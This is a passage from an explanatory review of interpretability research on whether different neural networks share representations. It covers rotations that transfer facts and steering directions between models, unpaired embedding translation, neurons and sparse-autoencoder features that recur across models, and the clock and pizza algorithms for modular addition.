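Cheng and colleagues tested 20 pairs drawn from 12 language models, which spanned eight families and had 1.5 billion to 27 billion parameters. They used 8,800 facts covering 16 relations, such as capitals and authors. For each pair, they kept only the facts that both models could already recall. They fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 facts, chose the layers using a second set and measured success on a third, with different subjects in each set. A swap counted as successful if the recipient gave the donor's answer.

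| Vector put in place of "Germany" | Successful swaps (median) | Range over the 20 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's own vector for "France" | 55% | 44–65% |
| The donor's vector, rotated and scaled | 41% | 34–46% |
| Best control, such as a random or shuffled rotation | at most 2.2% | 0.6–2.2% |

The 55% is the fairer baseline, because even the recipient's own vector often fails to change the answer. The donor's vector does about three quarters as well as the recipient's own.

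Maps more flexible than the rotation hardly helped. A small neural network did significantly better than the rotation in one pair and worse in 11, as did ridge regression, a linear map fitted with a penalty on large weights. A rescaled version of ridge regression came closest, doing better in four pairs and worse in three. This suggests that most of what can transfer lies in the shared geometry, although the flexible maps may also have had too little data, since they were fitted on fewer than 5,000 facts.

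Rotations can also be chained. Mapping from model A to model C through a third model, B, kept a median of 99% of the direct map's accuracy, and a rotation restricted to 256 principal components per model kept 74%.

Most surprisingly, a rotated donor vector recovered 18% of the facts that the recipient apparently stores but can't recall, compared with 1.1% or less for the controls, according to EconoTimes' *Stanford Team Uses Plato’s Key to Transfer AI Signals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues take this as a sign that a poor key can prevent recall even when the knowledge is present. Alternatively, the donor's vector may already contain part of the answer.

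This is much stronger evidence than an ordinary stitch. Random clusters would not pass, because the map has to work for subjects that were not used to fit it. But the test covers only factual recall, which mainly requires a vector to identify the country or book the sentence is about. That may be one of the easier things for two models to represent alike. The experiment doesn't show whether the same conversion would preserve a half-finished argument or a plan.

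### Moving steering directions and probes

A steering direction is a vector that pushes a model's output towards some word or behaviour when added to the model's activations. The word directions that Murphy and Brostow compared by CKA can be used for steering, so they also tested whether a direction from one model can steer another.

They fitted a rotation on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others, over 56 pairings of language models from different families. They tested the side effects of pushing a model towards a word. Pushing it towards "dog", for example, should also raise the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor". They correlated the side effects of the transferred direction with those of the receiving model's own direction across 2,499 other words.

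The correlation was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. The best linear map reached 0.85 and 0.78, while a rotation fitted to shuffled words scored about zero. However, a linear map fitted only to the models' final word tables reached 0.68, so the layers in between added a fairly modest amount.

Murphy and Brostow also transferred directions from language models into Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures. They placed two photographs of dogs side by side and added a rotated "elephant minus dog" direction to one half. Across similar tests with various objects, the model named the new object only in the altered half 92% of the time. Part of the effect didn't depend on what was in the picture, though, since the same kind of direction made the model name the new object in 26% of blank grey images.

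Qwen3-VL had learned from images paired with text, which could explain why the transfer worked. A repeat of the test therefore used 19 image classifiers that had never seen text. In all 437 pairings with language models, the transferred direction made the intended class more likely, multiplying its odds by about 20 on average. On a logarithmic scale, this is 23% of the effect of the classifier's own directions. Two thirds of the increase also went to closely related classes, so most of what transferred was the general kind of object.

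A rotation is also enough to connect models trained on different languages. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) used separately trained models, each limited to one language, and looked for a sentence's translation by finding the nearest vector in the other model. This found the right translation 0.2% of the time without a map and, after a rotation, 88.7% of the time on average across 72 source-target language pairs. More flexible maps brought the vectors closer together on average but found the right translation less often, because stretching the space distorted its angles.

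The same approach should let researchers reuse tools across models. A linear probe, for example, is a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as whether a text is positive, from a model's activations. *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* trains a probe on one model, converts a second model's activations into the first model's space, and runs the same probe on them.

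Another forum post, *Features of SAEs are universal*, tested sparse autoencoders, which are secondary networks that break a model's activations into a few active features at a time. A sparse autoencoder trained on one model had a negative reconstruction score when applied directly to a second model's activations, and it became usable only after a rotation. The evidence comes from a toy model and nine copies of a 70-million-parameter model with different random seeds, so it doesn't establish the same for large models.

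### Translation without paired examples

All of these maps rely on pairs of representations, taken from both models for the same words, facts or sentences. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built a map without such pairs. They worked with embedding models, which turn a whole passage of text into one vector, mostly for use in search. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from one model and a million from another, computed from sets of text with no passages in common. It must predict the vector that the second model would give to a passage that only the first has processed.

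vec2vec sends each vector through a small network into a shared space, and from there into either model's space. Training combines four goals:

- **Plausibility.** Auxiliary networks try to tell translated vectors from real ones, and vectors from the two models apart in the shared space. The translator learns to make them fail.
- **Reconstruction.** A vector sent into the shared space and back into its own space should return unchanged.
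- **Cycle consistency.** A vector translated into the other model's space and back should also return unchanged.
- **Preserved geometry.** The dot products between vectors should stay the same after translation.

A translator could produce realistic vectors that belong to the wrong passages, so plausibility alone isn't enough. In one pair of models, removing any one of the cycle-consistency goal, the geometry goal, or the plausibility check in the shared space reduced accuracy from 91% to zero.

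Jha and colleagues tested whether each translated vector was closest to the correct one among 8,192 candidates. Across 20 combinations of source and target models, accuracy was 82% to 100%. Six of these combinations provide little evidence, because they involve models built on the same base network, BERT, whose vectors matched at least 99% of the time without translation. In the other 14, untranslated vectors did no better than chance, so the accuracy there came from the translation.

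It was also unreliable. Jha and colleagues reported the best of several training runs, and when they tested 15 random seeds on unrelated models, only three reached 80% accuracy. On medical records, which are very different from the questions and Wikipedia passages used in training, accuracy between unrelated models ranged from 1% to 60%.

Dar found a simpler method that avoids most of this instability. It groups each model's vectors into 20 clusters, then looks for the pairing under which the similarities between clusters in one model best match those in the other. The matched cluster centres serve as anchors for relative representations, which the method uses to pair passages roughly. It fits a rotation to these pairs, then alternates between improving the pairs and improving the map. The final map is linear, an average of several rotations.

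With 60,000 sentences in total, Dar's method reached 96% to 100% accuracy on the same 20 combinations. It took under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, whereas vec2vec needed one to seven days on a graphics card. One pair of models needed 30 clusters, and its accuracy still occasionally fell to about 90%.

These results are hard to explain as an artefact of the map, because the method has no pairs to learn from and can use only the shapes of the two sets of vectors. It also has to identify individual sentences, which takes far more detail than sorting them into ten classes. However, the models all process text and have similar purposes, and both sets of passages came from the same collection. The results also suggest that someone who steals a database of vectors may be able to recover information about the texts. For some pairs of models, Jha and colleagues extracted at least some information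 from 80% of a sample of 50 emails.

Matching images with text is harder. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers attempted it without paired examples in *It's a (Blind) Match!* (2025). They had to pair up two given sets of vectors, whereas vec2vec has to produce a new vector for a text that the target model has never processed. Jha and colleagues note that the solver handles small sets. Ten items allow about 3.6 million pairings and 100 items allow about 10^158, so success on a small set does not show that the solver could match a large, varied collection of photographs with their captions.

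Jha and colleagues translated a text-only model's representations of captions into the representation space of CLIP, a model trained on images and text together. The right photograph was among the 16 closest of 5,000 in 23% of cases, compared with 75% when CLIP processed the captions itself and 0.3% by chance. However, CLIP had already learned from captioned images how pictures relate to text, so only the translation from one text representation to the other was done without paired examples.

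## Neurons and features found in many networks

Stitching tests whether whole layers are compatible. Two networks may also share individual features, such as a detector for curves or a neuron that responds to places in Canada. Universality is the claim that different networks learn the same features, or even the same circuits built from them. The claim about circuits is stronger because two networks can combine the same features differently.

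Networks can share a layer's geometry without sharing its neurons, as the rotated copy in the first section does, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose two networks each have a layer of two neurons. The first neuron detects curves in both networks. The second responds to colour in one network and to size in the other, and its activations have three times the standard deviation of the first neuron's. If curves, colour and size are uncorrelated across the inputs, CKA between the layers is 1/82, or about 0.01, even though half of the neurons match perfectly.

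### Curve detectors

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, proposed universality as the last of three openly speculative claims about neural networks. They took it as settled that the first layer of an image classifier learns to detect edges at various angles. Their own evidence came from two kinds of neuron in slightly later layers. Curve detectors respond to curved lines in a particular orientation. High-low frequency detectors respond to fine detail on one side and smooth texture on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against a blurred background. They found both kinds in four image classifiers with different architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a ResNet), and some such low-level features in networks trained on photographs of places instead of objects.

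"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" makes a strong case that certain neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. The neurons responded to artificial curves, and when a curve was gradually rotated, each neuron stopped firing as the neuron for the next orientation began. The researchers also used their understanding of the circuit to set a curve detector's weights by hand, and the result behaved much like the original.

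The evidence that other networks have the same neurons was much weaker, and Olah and colleagues called it anecdotal. They also pointed out that matching neurons by correlation, as earlier studies had done, can pair neurons that detect different things, such as fur and dogs' bodies. They didn't know whether curves were typical or just an easy case.

### Counting the neurons that recur

*Rosetta Neurons* (2023) describes an automatic search for shared neurons in eight vision models that differ in architecture and training. Three of the models generate images and five only analyse them. The researchers used a generator to produce 1,600 pictures, ran these through the other models, and recorded where in each picture every neuron was active. They kept a pair of neurons only if each was among the other's five best matches, then merged duplicates.

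About 50 shared concepts typically emerged for each set of pictures. For pictures of a tench, a kind of fish, they included the fish, the head, hand and shirt of the person holding it, and contours, shading and skin tone. This is much broader evidence than two kinds of detector, though the number doesn't measure what share of all neurons recur. Correlation also caused at least one doubtful match. In a picture that didn't show a dog's tongue, two paired neurons that seemed to detect one were active where it would normally be.

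Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, measured how common shared neurons are. They compared five copies of an early language model, GPT2-medium, that differed only in their random seeds. Models this similar should be the most likely to share neurons. They ran 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) through all five copies. For each neuron in one copy, they then found the neuron in each of the other four whose activity correlated with it most closely.

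With so many candidates, some correlation is inevitable. Gurnee and colleagues therefore repeated the search after randomly mixing the neurons in each layer, which is roughly a rotation, and computed

excess correlation = average over the other copies of (best match among real neurons − best match among mixed neurons).

If single neurons were no more meaningful than any other direction, mixing them would make little difference and the excess correlation would be close to zero. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, though they acknowledged that no threshold is principled. Of the 98,304 neurons, 1,253 qualified, or about 1.3%. The share was 1.26% in Pythia-160M, a small model from another family, and 4.16% in GPT2-small.

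The number of distinct shared features is probably lower still, because many universal neurons were near-duplicates. For example, 105 neurons responded to the start of a text.

The neurons that did recur were easy to interpret. The most common type responds to a single word or part of a word. Eighteen of the 26 letters had a universal neuron that responds to the letter itself and, more weakly, to words starting with it. Others respond to plurals, negation, a topic such as Japan, or a comma in the previous token. Universal neurons were usually inactive and occasionally very active. They also tended to have large weights, which training penalises, so they presumably improve the network's predictions enough to offset the penalty.

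Neurons with no individual counterpart in another network can still play similar roles. In all five copies of GPT2-medium, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of words, such as years, become increasingly common past the model's midpoint. Near the very end, neurons that lower such probabilities become more common than those that raise them.

Gurnee and colleagues wondered whether larger models have a smaller share of universal neurons, but they had too few models to tell. Pythia-160M is close in size to GPT2-small but had a much lower share, so size alone can't explain the differences between models.

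In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) looked for matching neurons in language models with up to about 30 billion parameters and vision models with up to about 5 billion. They compared models of similar size from different families and counted a pair of neurons only if each was the other's best match. The number of pairs grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7.

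Their language models had between about 40,000 and 2 million neurons. Over that fifty-fold range, these powers imply that the number of shared neurons grows by a factor of 7 to 15, so the fraction of neurons that are shared falls to between a seventh and a third of what it was.

The matching method doesn't seem to produce this trend by itself. Untrained networks had few matches, as did trained networks when one network's inputs were shuffled (roughly 20 to 100 pairs). Neither count grew steadily with size. The method sets no minimum correlation for a match, so its counts aren't comparable with Gurnee and colleagues' percentages.

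The shared neurons also became more selective in larger models, while the rest did not. In one test, Dravid and colleagues used a single shared neuron to pick out JavaScript from code in several languages. It scored 0.98, where 1 is perfect. A neuron that also responded to JavaScript but had no counterpart in the other model scored 0.09, barely better than random selection at 0.06. This is only one example, but it suggests that recurrence is a useful clue to which neurons are worth studying.

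### Why most neurons have no counterpart

A neuron without a counterpart may represent something that the other network never learned. Or both networks may have learned the same features but spread them over different combinations of neurons. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. They gave the example of a car detector in InceptionV1 whose signal appeared in the next layer in several neurons that mainly detected dogs. They suggested that superposition lets a network store more features than it has neurons.

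Dravid and colleagues use superposition to explain their growth rates. They rank features from most to least important and assume that the feature at rank r has importance r^−β, with β above 1. A network with N neurons then divides a limited budget among them:

maximise Σᵣ r^−β · log(1 + sᵣ), subject to Σᵣ sᵣ ≤ κN.

Here sᵣ measures how strongly feature r dominates the neuron that represents it best, and κ is a constant. Because of the logarithm, isolating a feature further helps less if it is already well isolated. At the best division, a small increase in budget must help equally for every feature that receives any. This gives sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank r₀, and zero beyond it. Using the whole budget makes r₀ grow as N^(1/β), more slowly than the number of neurons. The measured exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between about 1.4 and 2.

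This accounts for the trend, but it isn't evidence for universality, because the model assumes that separately trained networks have the same ranked list of features.

In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata argues that the field was wrong about superposition. He helped find the car circuit but now considers it a misreading, because no later neuron reads out the supposedly hidden combination. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a much newer language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main function and about another 7% have two related functions.

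However, readable neurons may not recur across networks. Cammarata trained improved versions of InceptionV1 across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons were readable at every size but responded to different categories. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one has separate neurons for many kinds of car. Suppose 10% of the photographs show cars and 1% show sports cars. A perfect car neuron and a perfect sports-car neuron would have a correlation of 0.30, which is below Gurnee and colleagues' threshold for universality.

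This could explain why so few neurons match without invoking superposition. But the five copies of GPT2-medium were all the same size, so for this explanation to hold, the random seed alone would have to change how a network divides its subjects. Repeating Gurnee and colleagues' count on several copies of Cammarata's networks would test this directly.

Researchers still disagree about whether he is right about readability. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts to a language model's computation at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also report that neurons are predictable and easy to describe. But in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) found that the largest Gemma 3 model needs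 about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. According to a *Media Monitor* (2026) summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch.

The dispute shows that matching neurons by their labels is risky. InceptionV1 has a well-known neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. In 2020, Olah and colleagues, including Cammarata, wrote that it was not responding to anything the two had in common. *Media Monitor* reports that Cammarata now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both. If the same person can read one neuron in two incompatible ways, we may well be wrong to treat two neurons as the same, or as different, because of their labels.

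### Matching features from sparse autoencoders

Much of the field has assumed that superposition is real and looked for features in combinations of neurons. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder. It approximates a layer's activation vector x as

x ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) · dᵢ,

where b is a fixed offset, each dᵢ is a direction in the layer's space, and fᵢ(x) is how strongly feature i is active. The list of directions is called a dictionary, and it is usually much longer than the number of neurons. In a common version, only the k most active features may be used for any one input. Training adjusts the directions, and the small network that computes the fᵢ, so that the sum comes as close to x as possible. The hope is that each direction ends up standing for a single property of the input.

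The simplest way to compare two language models is to train an autoencoder on each, run the same text through both, and pair the features whose activations correlate best. Lan and colleagues did this in 2024. According to *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026), this matching finds partners for only a minority of features.

When autoencoders find different features in two networks, the difference may come from the autoencoders rather than the networks. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that autoencoders trained on the same activations with different random seeds find different features. According to Ognev and colleagues, this disagreement covers most features. A mismatch between the features found in two networks is therefore weak evidence against universality. A fair test would compare the match rate between two networks with the match rate between two autoencoders trained on one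 of them.

### Learning one dictionary for several networks

A crosscoder avoids matching by learning a single dictionary for two networks, A and B. Feature i has one activation, fᵢ(x), for each input, but a separate direction in each network, dᵢᴬ and dᵢᴮ. The same activations must therefore reconstruct both layers. To see whether a feature belongs to both networks, researchers compare the lengths of its two directions:

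Rᵢ = ‖dᵢᴬ‖ / (‖dᵢᴬ‖ + ‖dᵢᴮ‖).

A value of 0.5 means that the networks use the feature equally, and a value of 1 means that only A uses it.

Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, explain why crosscoders favour shared features. Training minimises the combined reconstruction error of the two networks, so a feature that helps reconstruct both reduces the error more than one that helps with only one. They tested this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated networks. Crosscoders consistently learned these exclusive concepts later than the shared ones. When they compared versions of Llama and Qwen with about 8 billion parameters each, even the 500 features that leaned most towards Llama had an average R of 0.89 rather than 1.

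Jiralerspong and Bricken address this by reserving part of the dictionary for each network. When they reserved 5% of features as exclusive, they found one in Qwen that controls alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and one in Llama for American exceptionalism. On the artificial data, this method recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but generally also produced more false positives. The researchers choose the reserved share in advance, so it doesn't measure how much the networks differ.

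Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), in *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, give more direct evidence that crosscoders exaggerate sharing. They trained two small language models from scratch, an ordinary transformer and a mixture of experts, which sends each token through only a few of its specialised parts. A standard crosscoder classed many features as shared even though their directions in the two models were almost perpendicular.

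This argument is weaker than it looks, because separately trained networks can differ by an arbitrary rotation. *Features of SAEs are universal* reports that the rotation between networks with different seeds looked completely random. In a large space, a random rotation leaves almost every direction nearly perpendicular to where it started, including the directions of features the networks share. Jiralerspong and Bricken's objection doesn't depend on these angles.

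Other methods extend the shared dictionary to more than two networks. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues trained one dictionary on several vision models. Each training step computes feature activations from one randomly chosen model and uses them to reconstruct the activations of all the models. Researchers can then search for the image that most activates a given feature in each model, and compare these images by eye to check whether the feature represents the same thing in every model.

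Ognev and colleagues did something similar for four language models with about 1 billion parameters each, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. These models split text into tokens differently, so the team first cut each text into stretches that end at the same place in all four. Half of the time during training, the choice of active features depended on all four models, after a rescaling that kept the model with the largest activations from dominating. The other half of the time, it depended on one model picked at random. Each model's feature activations had to reconstruct that model's own layer and, after another rescaling, the layers of the other three.

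| Test | Separate dictionaries | One shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a model's variation explained, average | 0.831 | 0.803 |
| Share explained from another model's feature activations | not applicable | 0.749 |
| Prediction quality kept when the reconstruction replaces the layer | 0.963 | 0.957 |

Sharing features across models has surprisingly little downside. When features were selected independently for each model, a shared feature's activations correlated 1.8 times as strongly across models as the activations of features matched after separate training.

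Part of this agreement arises because training explicitly rewarded features that work across models. Ognev and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only that a shared dictionary can be learned for the models they tested. Their best evidence for something more general is that they could freeze the dictionary and attach new models to it, with reconstructions nearly as good as those from a dedicated autoencoder. The new models did not influence which features were in the dictionary, but they had their own trained maps into and out of it, which leaves some of the flexibility that makes ordinary stitching hard to interpret.

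Autoencoders are unstable, so each network may have many different dictionaries that describe it about equally well. If so, joint training may pick one that happens to suit all four. The result would still show that the networks have a lot of information in common, since unrelated networks would be unlikely to have any such dictionary. But it wouldn't show that these are the features each network actually uses, or that four researchers working separately would have found them.

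### Dimensions that recur across 162 vision models

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, looked for shared features without using neurons or autoencoders. They ran 22,248 photographs of everyday objects, 12 for each of 1,854 categories, through 162 vision models. For each model, they computed the kernel S of the layer before the output, then approximated this similarity table as

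S ≈ W·Wᵀ,

where W has one row per photograph, 50 columns and no negative numbers. Each column is a "dimension" that gives every photograph a score. One dimension might have high scores for animals, and another for shiny things. These scores, like the entries of a kernel, are comparable across models.

Mahner and colleagues paired each model's 50 dimensions one to one with those of every other model. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its 161 partners, corrected so that zero is the level expected by chance. Across all 8,100 dimensions, universality ranged from almost zero to 0.54, with a median of about 0.22. Agreement between repeated analyses of a single model was typically 0.84, so even the most universal dimensions fell well short of a perfect match.

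The dimensions that recurred mostly represented kinds of object. Volunteers recruited online looked at the 64 highest-scoring photographs for each of 1,059 representative dimensions. They could see no pattern in 78% of the least universal dimensions, compared with 4% of the most universal ones. For 80% of the most universal dimensions, the photographs shared an object or concept, and sometimes a similar appearance as well. The universal dimensions also predicted human judgements of similarity better than the others did.

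But a dimension's universality was almost uncorrelated (0.01) with how much it contributed to a model's similarity table. The dimensions that differ between models account for as much of their geometry as the dimensions they share, and a score for the whole layer, such as CKA, can't separate the two.

Mahner and colleagues also asked what makes a model's dimensions more universal on average.

| Factor | Models compared | Effect on average universality |
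|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 162 | Correlation 0.08, not significant |
| Accuracy on ImageNet | 101 | Correlation −0.04, not significant |
| Architecture | 64, all trained on ImageNet | Not significant |
| Larger or smaller version of ImageNet | 12 | Not significant |
| Method of training without labels | 10 | Large, but not significant after correction for multiple tests |
| Visual task, with the same architecture and images | 23 | Large and significant |

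They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. That seems right for size, accuracy and probably architecture, but less certain for the training task. Among 23 networks that differed only in their task, those trained to recognise objects and scenes had the most universal dimensions, and those trained on simple image processing the least. The two kinds of training without labels also differed a lot, though ten models may be too few to confirm that difference. Training data can matter in extreme cases. A network trained only on faces scored 0.056, compared with 0.102 to 0.106 for similar networks trained on varied objects.

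The dimensions of larger models were not more universal on average, and neither were those of more accurate models. This counts against convergence, at least for these models and photographs. It doesn't contradict Dravid and colleagues' finding that larger models share more neurons. Mahner and colleagues gave every model exactly 50 dimensions, so their method can't detect an increase in the number of shared features. Their average is closer to the proportion of neurons that recur, which Dravid and colleagues found to fall with size.

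## Networks that behave alike but compute differently

Universality can also mean that networks trained on the same task use the same algorithm, reaching their answers by the same internal steps. Nobody can yet list all the steps inside a large language model, so researchers test this claim on tasks small enough for them to reverse-engineer the whole network.

### Addition on a clock face

Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Addition that wraps around in this way is called modular addition, and the clock can have any number of hours. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, used a clock with 113 hours. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the possible sums. It first memorised these, and much later began to get nearly all the other sums right. From its weights and activations, they worked out that it used these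 steps:

1. **Place each number on a circle.** On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30°, so 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. The network represents a number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which is (0.5, −0.87) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.
2. **Add the angles by multiplying coordinates.** The cosine of the total is cos A·cos B − sin A·sin B = 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87. The sine is sin A·cos B + cos A·sin B = −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The point (0.87, 0.5) is at 30°, or 1 o'clock.
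3. **Score every possible answer** by the cosine of its angle from that point. The correct answer, 1, gets the top score of 1.

A single circle separates the answers poorly. The wrong answers 0 and 2 both score 0.87, and with 113 hours the nearest wrong answers score 0.998. So the network repeats the calculation at several frequencies. At frequency 5, for example, each hour moves the hand by 150° instead of 30°, so 0 and 2 score −0.87. If we add the scores from both circles, the correct answer gets 2 and no wrong answer gets more than 1. Nanda and colleagues' network used five frequencies. Removing those five reduced its accuracy to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

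Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method the "clock" and found a second one, the "pizza". A pizza network also places the numbers on circles, but it averages the two points instead of adding their angles. For 10 and 3, the average is (0.25, 0.07), which lies inside the circle in the direction of 15°. The averages for the pairs (0, 1) and (11, 2) lie in the same direction, at different distances from the centre. All pairs with the same sum fall on one line through the centre, so the network only has to identify the line, or the thin pair of pizza slices around it. The pizza method requires absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, whereas the clock requires multiplication. A transformer can multiply using attention, the component that moves information between positions in the input.

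The pizza method has a weakness that the clock doesn't. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is exactly at the centre. The same is true of 2 and 8, although the sums are different. If w is the angle per hour, the two methods give answer c these scores:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor shrinks to zero as a and b approach opposite positions. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles, since numbers that are opposite on one circle may be close together on another. A pizza network got 32.8% of sums right when Zhong and colleagues kept only one of its circles, and 91.4% with three circles. A clock network with three circles got every sum right.

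Both kinds of network were trained on the same data and were perfectly accurate before this intervention. Which method a network learned depended largely on its design. Networks learned the pizza method when attention was weak and the clock method when it was strong. The transition was sharp, and it occurred at stronger attention in wider networks. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers used clean circles. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a curve in three dimensions, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how those networks add.

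### Rearranging five objects

Modular addition is one of many tasks called group operations, in which a rule combines any two elements into a third and every element can be undone. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied seven groups. Their main example was the 120 ways to rearrange five objects, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other.

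One proposed algorithm generalises the clock algorithm. In it, the network represents each rearrangement as a matrix, so that multiplying the matrices has the same effect as combining the rearrangements. To combine a and b, the network multiplies their matrices, then scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of M(a)·M(b)·M(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c is correct, because the product is then the identity matrix.

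Each group has a fixed list of basic matrix systems that work. For a clock, most of them are the circles of different frequencies. For rearrangements of five objects, the simplest useful system assigns +1 to those made of an even number of swaps and −1 to the rest, while another uses 4×4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The networks most often used two systems, typically these two, but some used more or different ones.

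They concluded that the evidence supports "weak" but not "strong" universality. Under weak universality, all networks learn solutions from one family that follows the same principles. Under strong universality, they would also learn the same members of that family.

Researchers disagree even about which family of circuits these networks learn. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered networks trained on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and found circuits based on cosets, which are sets of related rearrangements. One coset contains the 24 rearrangements that move the first object to third place. If one rearrangement does that, and the next moves whatever is in third place to fifth, the first object ends up fifth wherever the others go. A few such facts determine the answer without any matrix multiplication. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) attempted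 a unified account in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* and described yet another circuit.

There may be more than one correct explanation of how a network computes. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several different algorithms passed the usual causal tests for the same network. If all of these explanations are valid, two teams can disagree about the algorithm even when their networks are the same.

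### How abstractly to describe an algorithm

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that "clock" networks, "pizza" networks and ordinary feed-forward networks all use the same algorithm. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us add on a 12-hour clock by tracking only the remainders after division by 3 and 4. For 10 + 3, both remainders of the sum are 1, so the answer is 1, the only number from 0 to 11 with those remainders.

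The theorem applies only to clock sizes that split into factors, but networks also learn to add on clocks with a prime number of hours. McCracken and colleagues propose that the networks use an approximate version of it. A neuron tuned to one frequency is active for a set of answers that lie close together on that frequency's circle. Each frequency orders the numbers differently, so sets from different frequencies share few answers, and a handful of frequencies is enough to identify the correct one.

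They compare this to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connected points, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the points in a linked list or a queue. The account also predicts that the number of frequencies needed should grow only with the logarithm of the clock size, and in most of their networks it did. The exceptions were networks with a single hidden layer and no trained step for placing the numbers. These used about half as many frequencies as there were hours, and the team doesn't know why.

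Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the pure clock doesn't occur in practice. They downloaded one of Zhong and colleagues' clock networks and found that its first layer of neurons arranged the inputs on a filled disc, as a pizza network does. But a network that received the two numbers side by side, without adding them first, arranged the inputs on the surface of a doughnut. Despite the shared disc, the clock and pizza networks' outputs still differ. Zhong and colleagues found that the distance between the two numbers affected the pizza network's scores much more than the clock network's.

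Whether networks share an algorithm therefore depends on how much detail the description includes.

| What has to match | Two clocks with different frequencies | A clock and a pizza | Adding hours and rearranging objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact frequencies or matrices | No | Only by coincidence | No |
| The formula for each step | Yes | Disputed | Disputed |
| Combining several partial clues to the answer | Yes | Yes | Probably |

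The right level of detail for describing a network depends on what we want to predict. A sufficiently abstract description fits every correct network, since they all compute the sum. The remainder account is still informative because it predicts how many frequencies a network will learn. Unlike the pizza formula, though, it can't predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong.

Some apparent differences also come from how researchers analyse the networks. Multiplication on a clock seemed to need a messier algorithm than addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that researchers had been looking for the wrong waves. On a 7-hour clock, for example, every number except 0 is a power of 3: 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. To multiply 2 by 6, a network can add the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Once the numbers are relabelled by their exponents, the network is doing addition again. According to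 *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), even a model that produces its answers as images adds with waves and the same trigonometric identities.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune and colleagues compare two networks with much larger internal differences. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's position and outputting that pixel's colour, so the picture shows the network's behaviour on every possible input. Each neuron's activations across all positions also form a picture, which makes the whole computation visible.

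The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by repeatedly choosing which of 15 would be the parents of the next generation. Over many generations, their choices produced a network that draws a skull. Kumar and colleagues then started a second network with the same layers from random weights and trained it by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce error. It learned to draw an effectively identical skull.

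In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers. Separate neurons correspond to the overall shape, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained network shows this symmetry only at its output, and the pictures its neurons produce are a patchwork of irregular shapes.

In the bred network, changing one weight alters how far the skull's mouth opens, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any single weight distorts the picture in a way that has no recognisable meaning. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation *fractured*, because it computes the two halves of the face separately, and *entangled*, because parts that should be independent affect each other. They chose the examples that showed each network at its best, and published the full set of changes.

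The trained network could contain an orderly representation hidden by a rotation, as in the first section's example. Kumar and colleagues tested for this by examining the network's principal components and by changing many weights at once in random directions, but the disorder remained. They found the same contrast for two other Picbreeder pictures.

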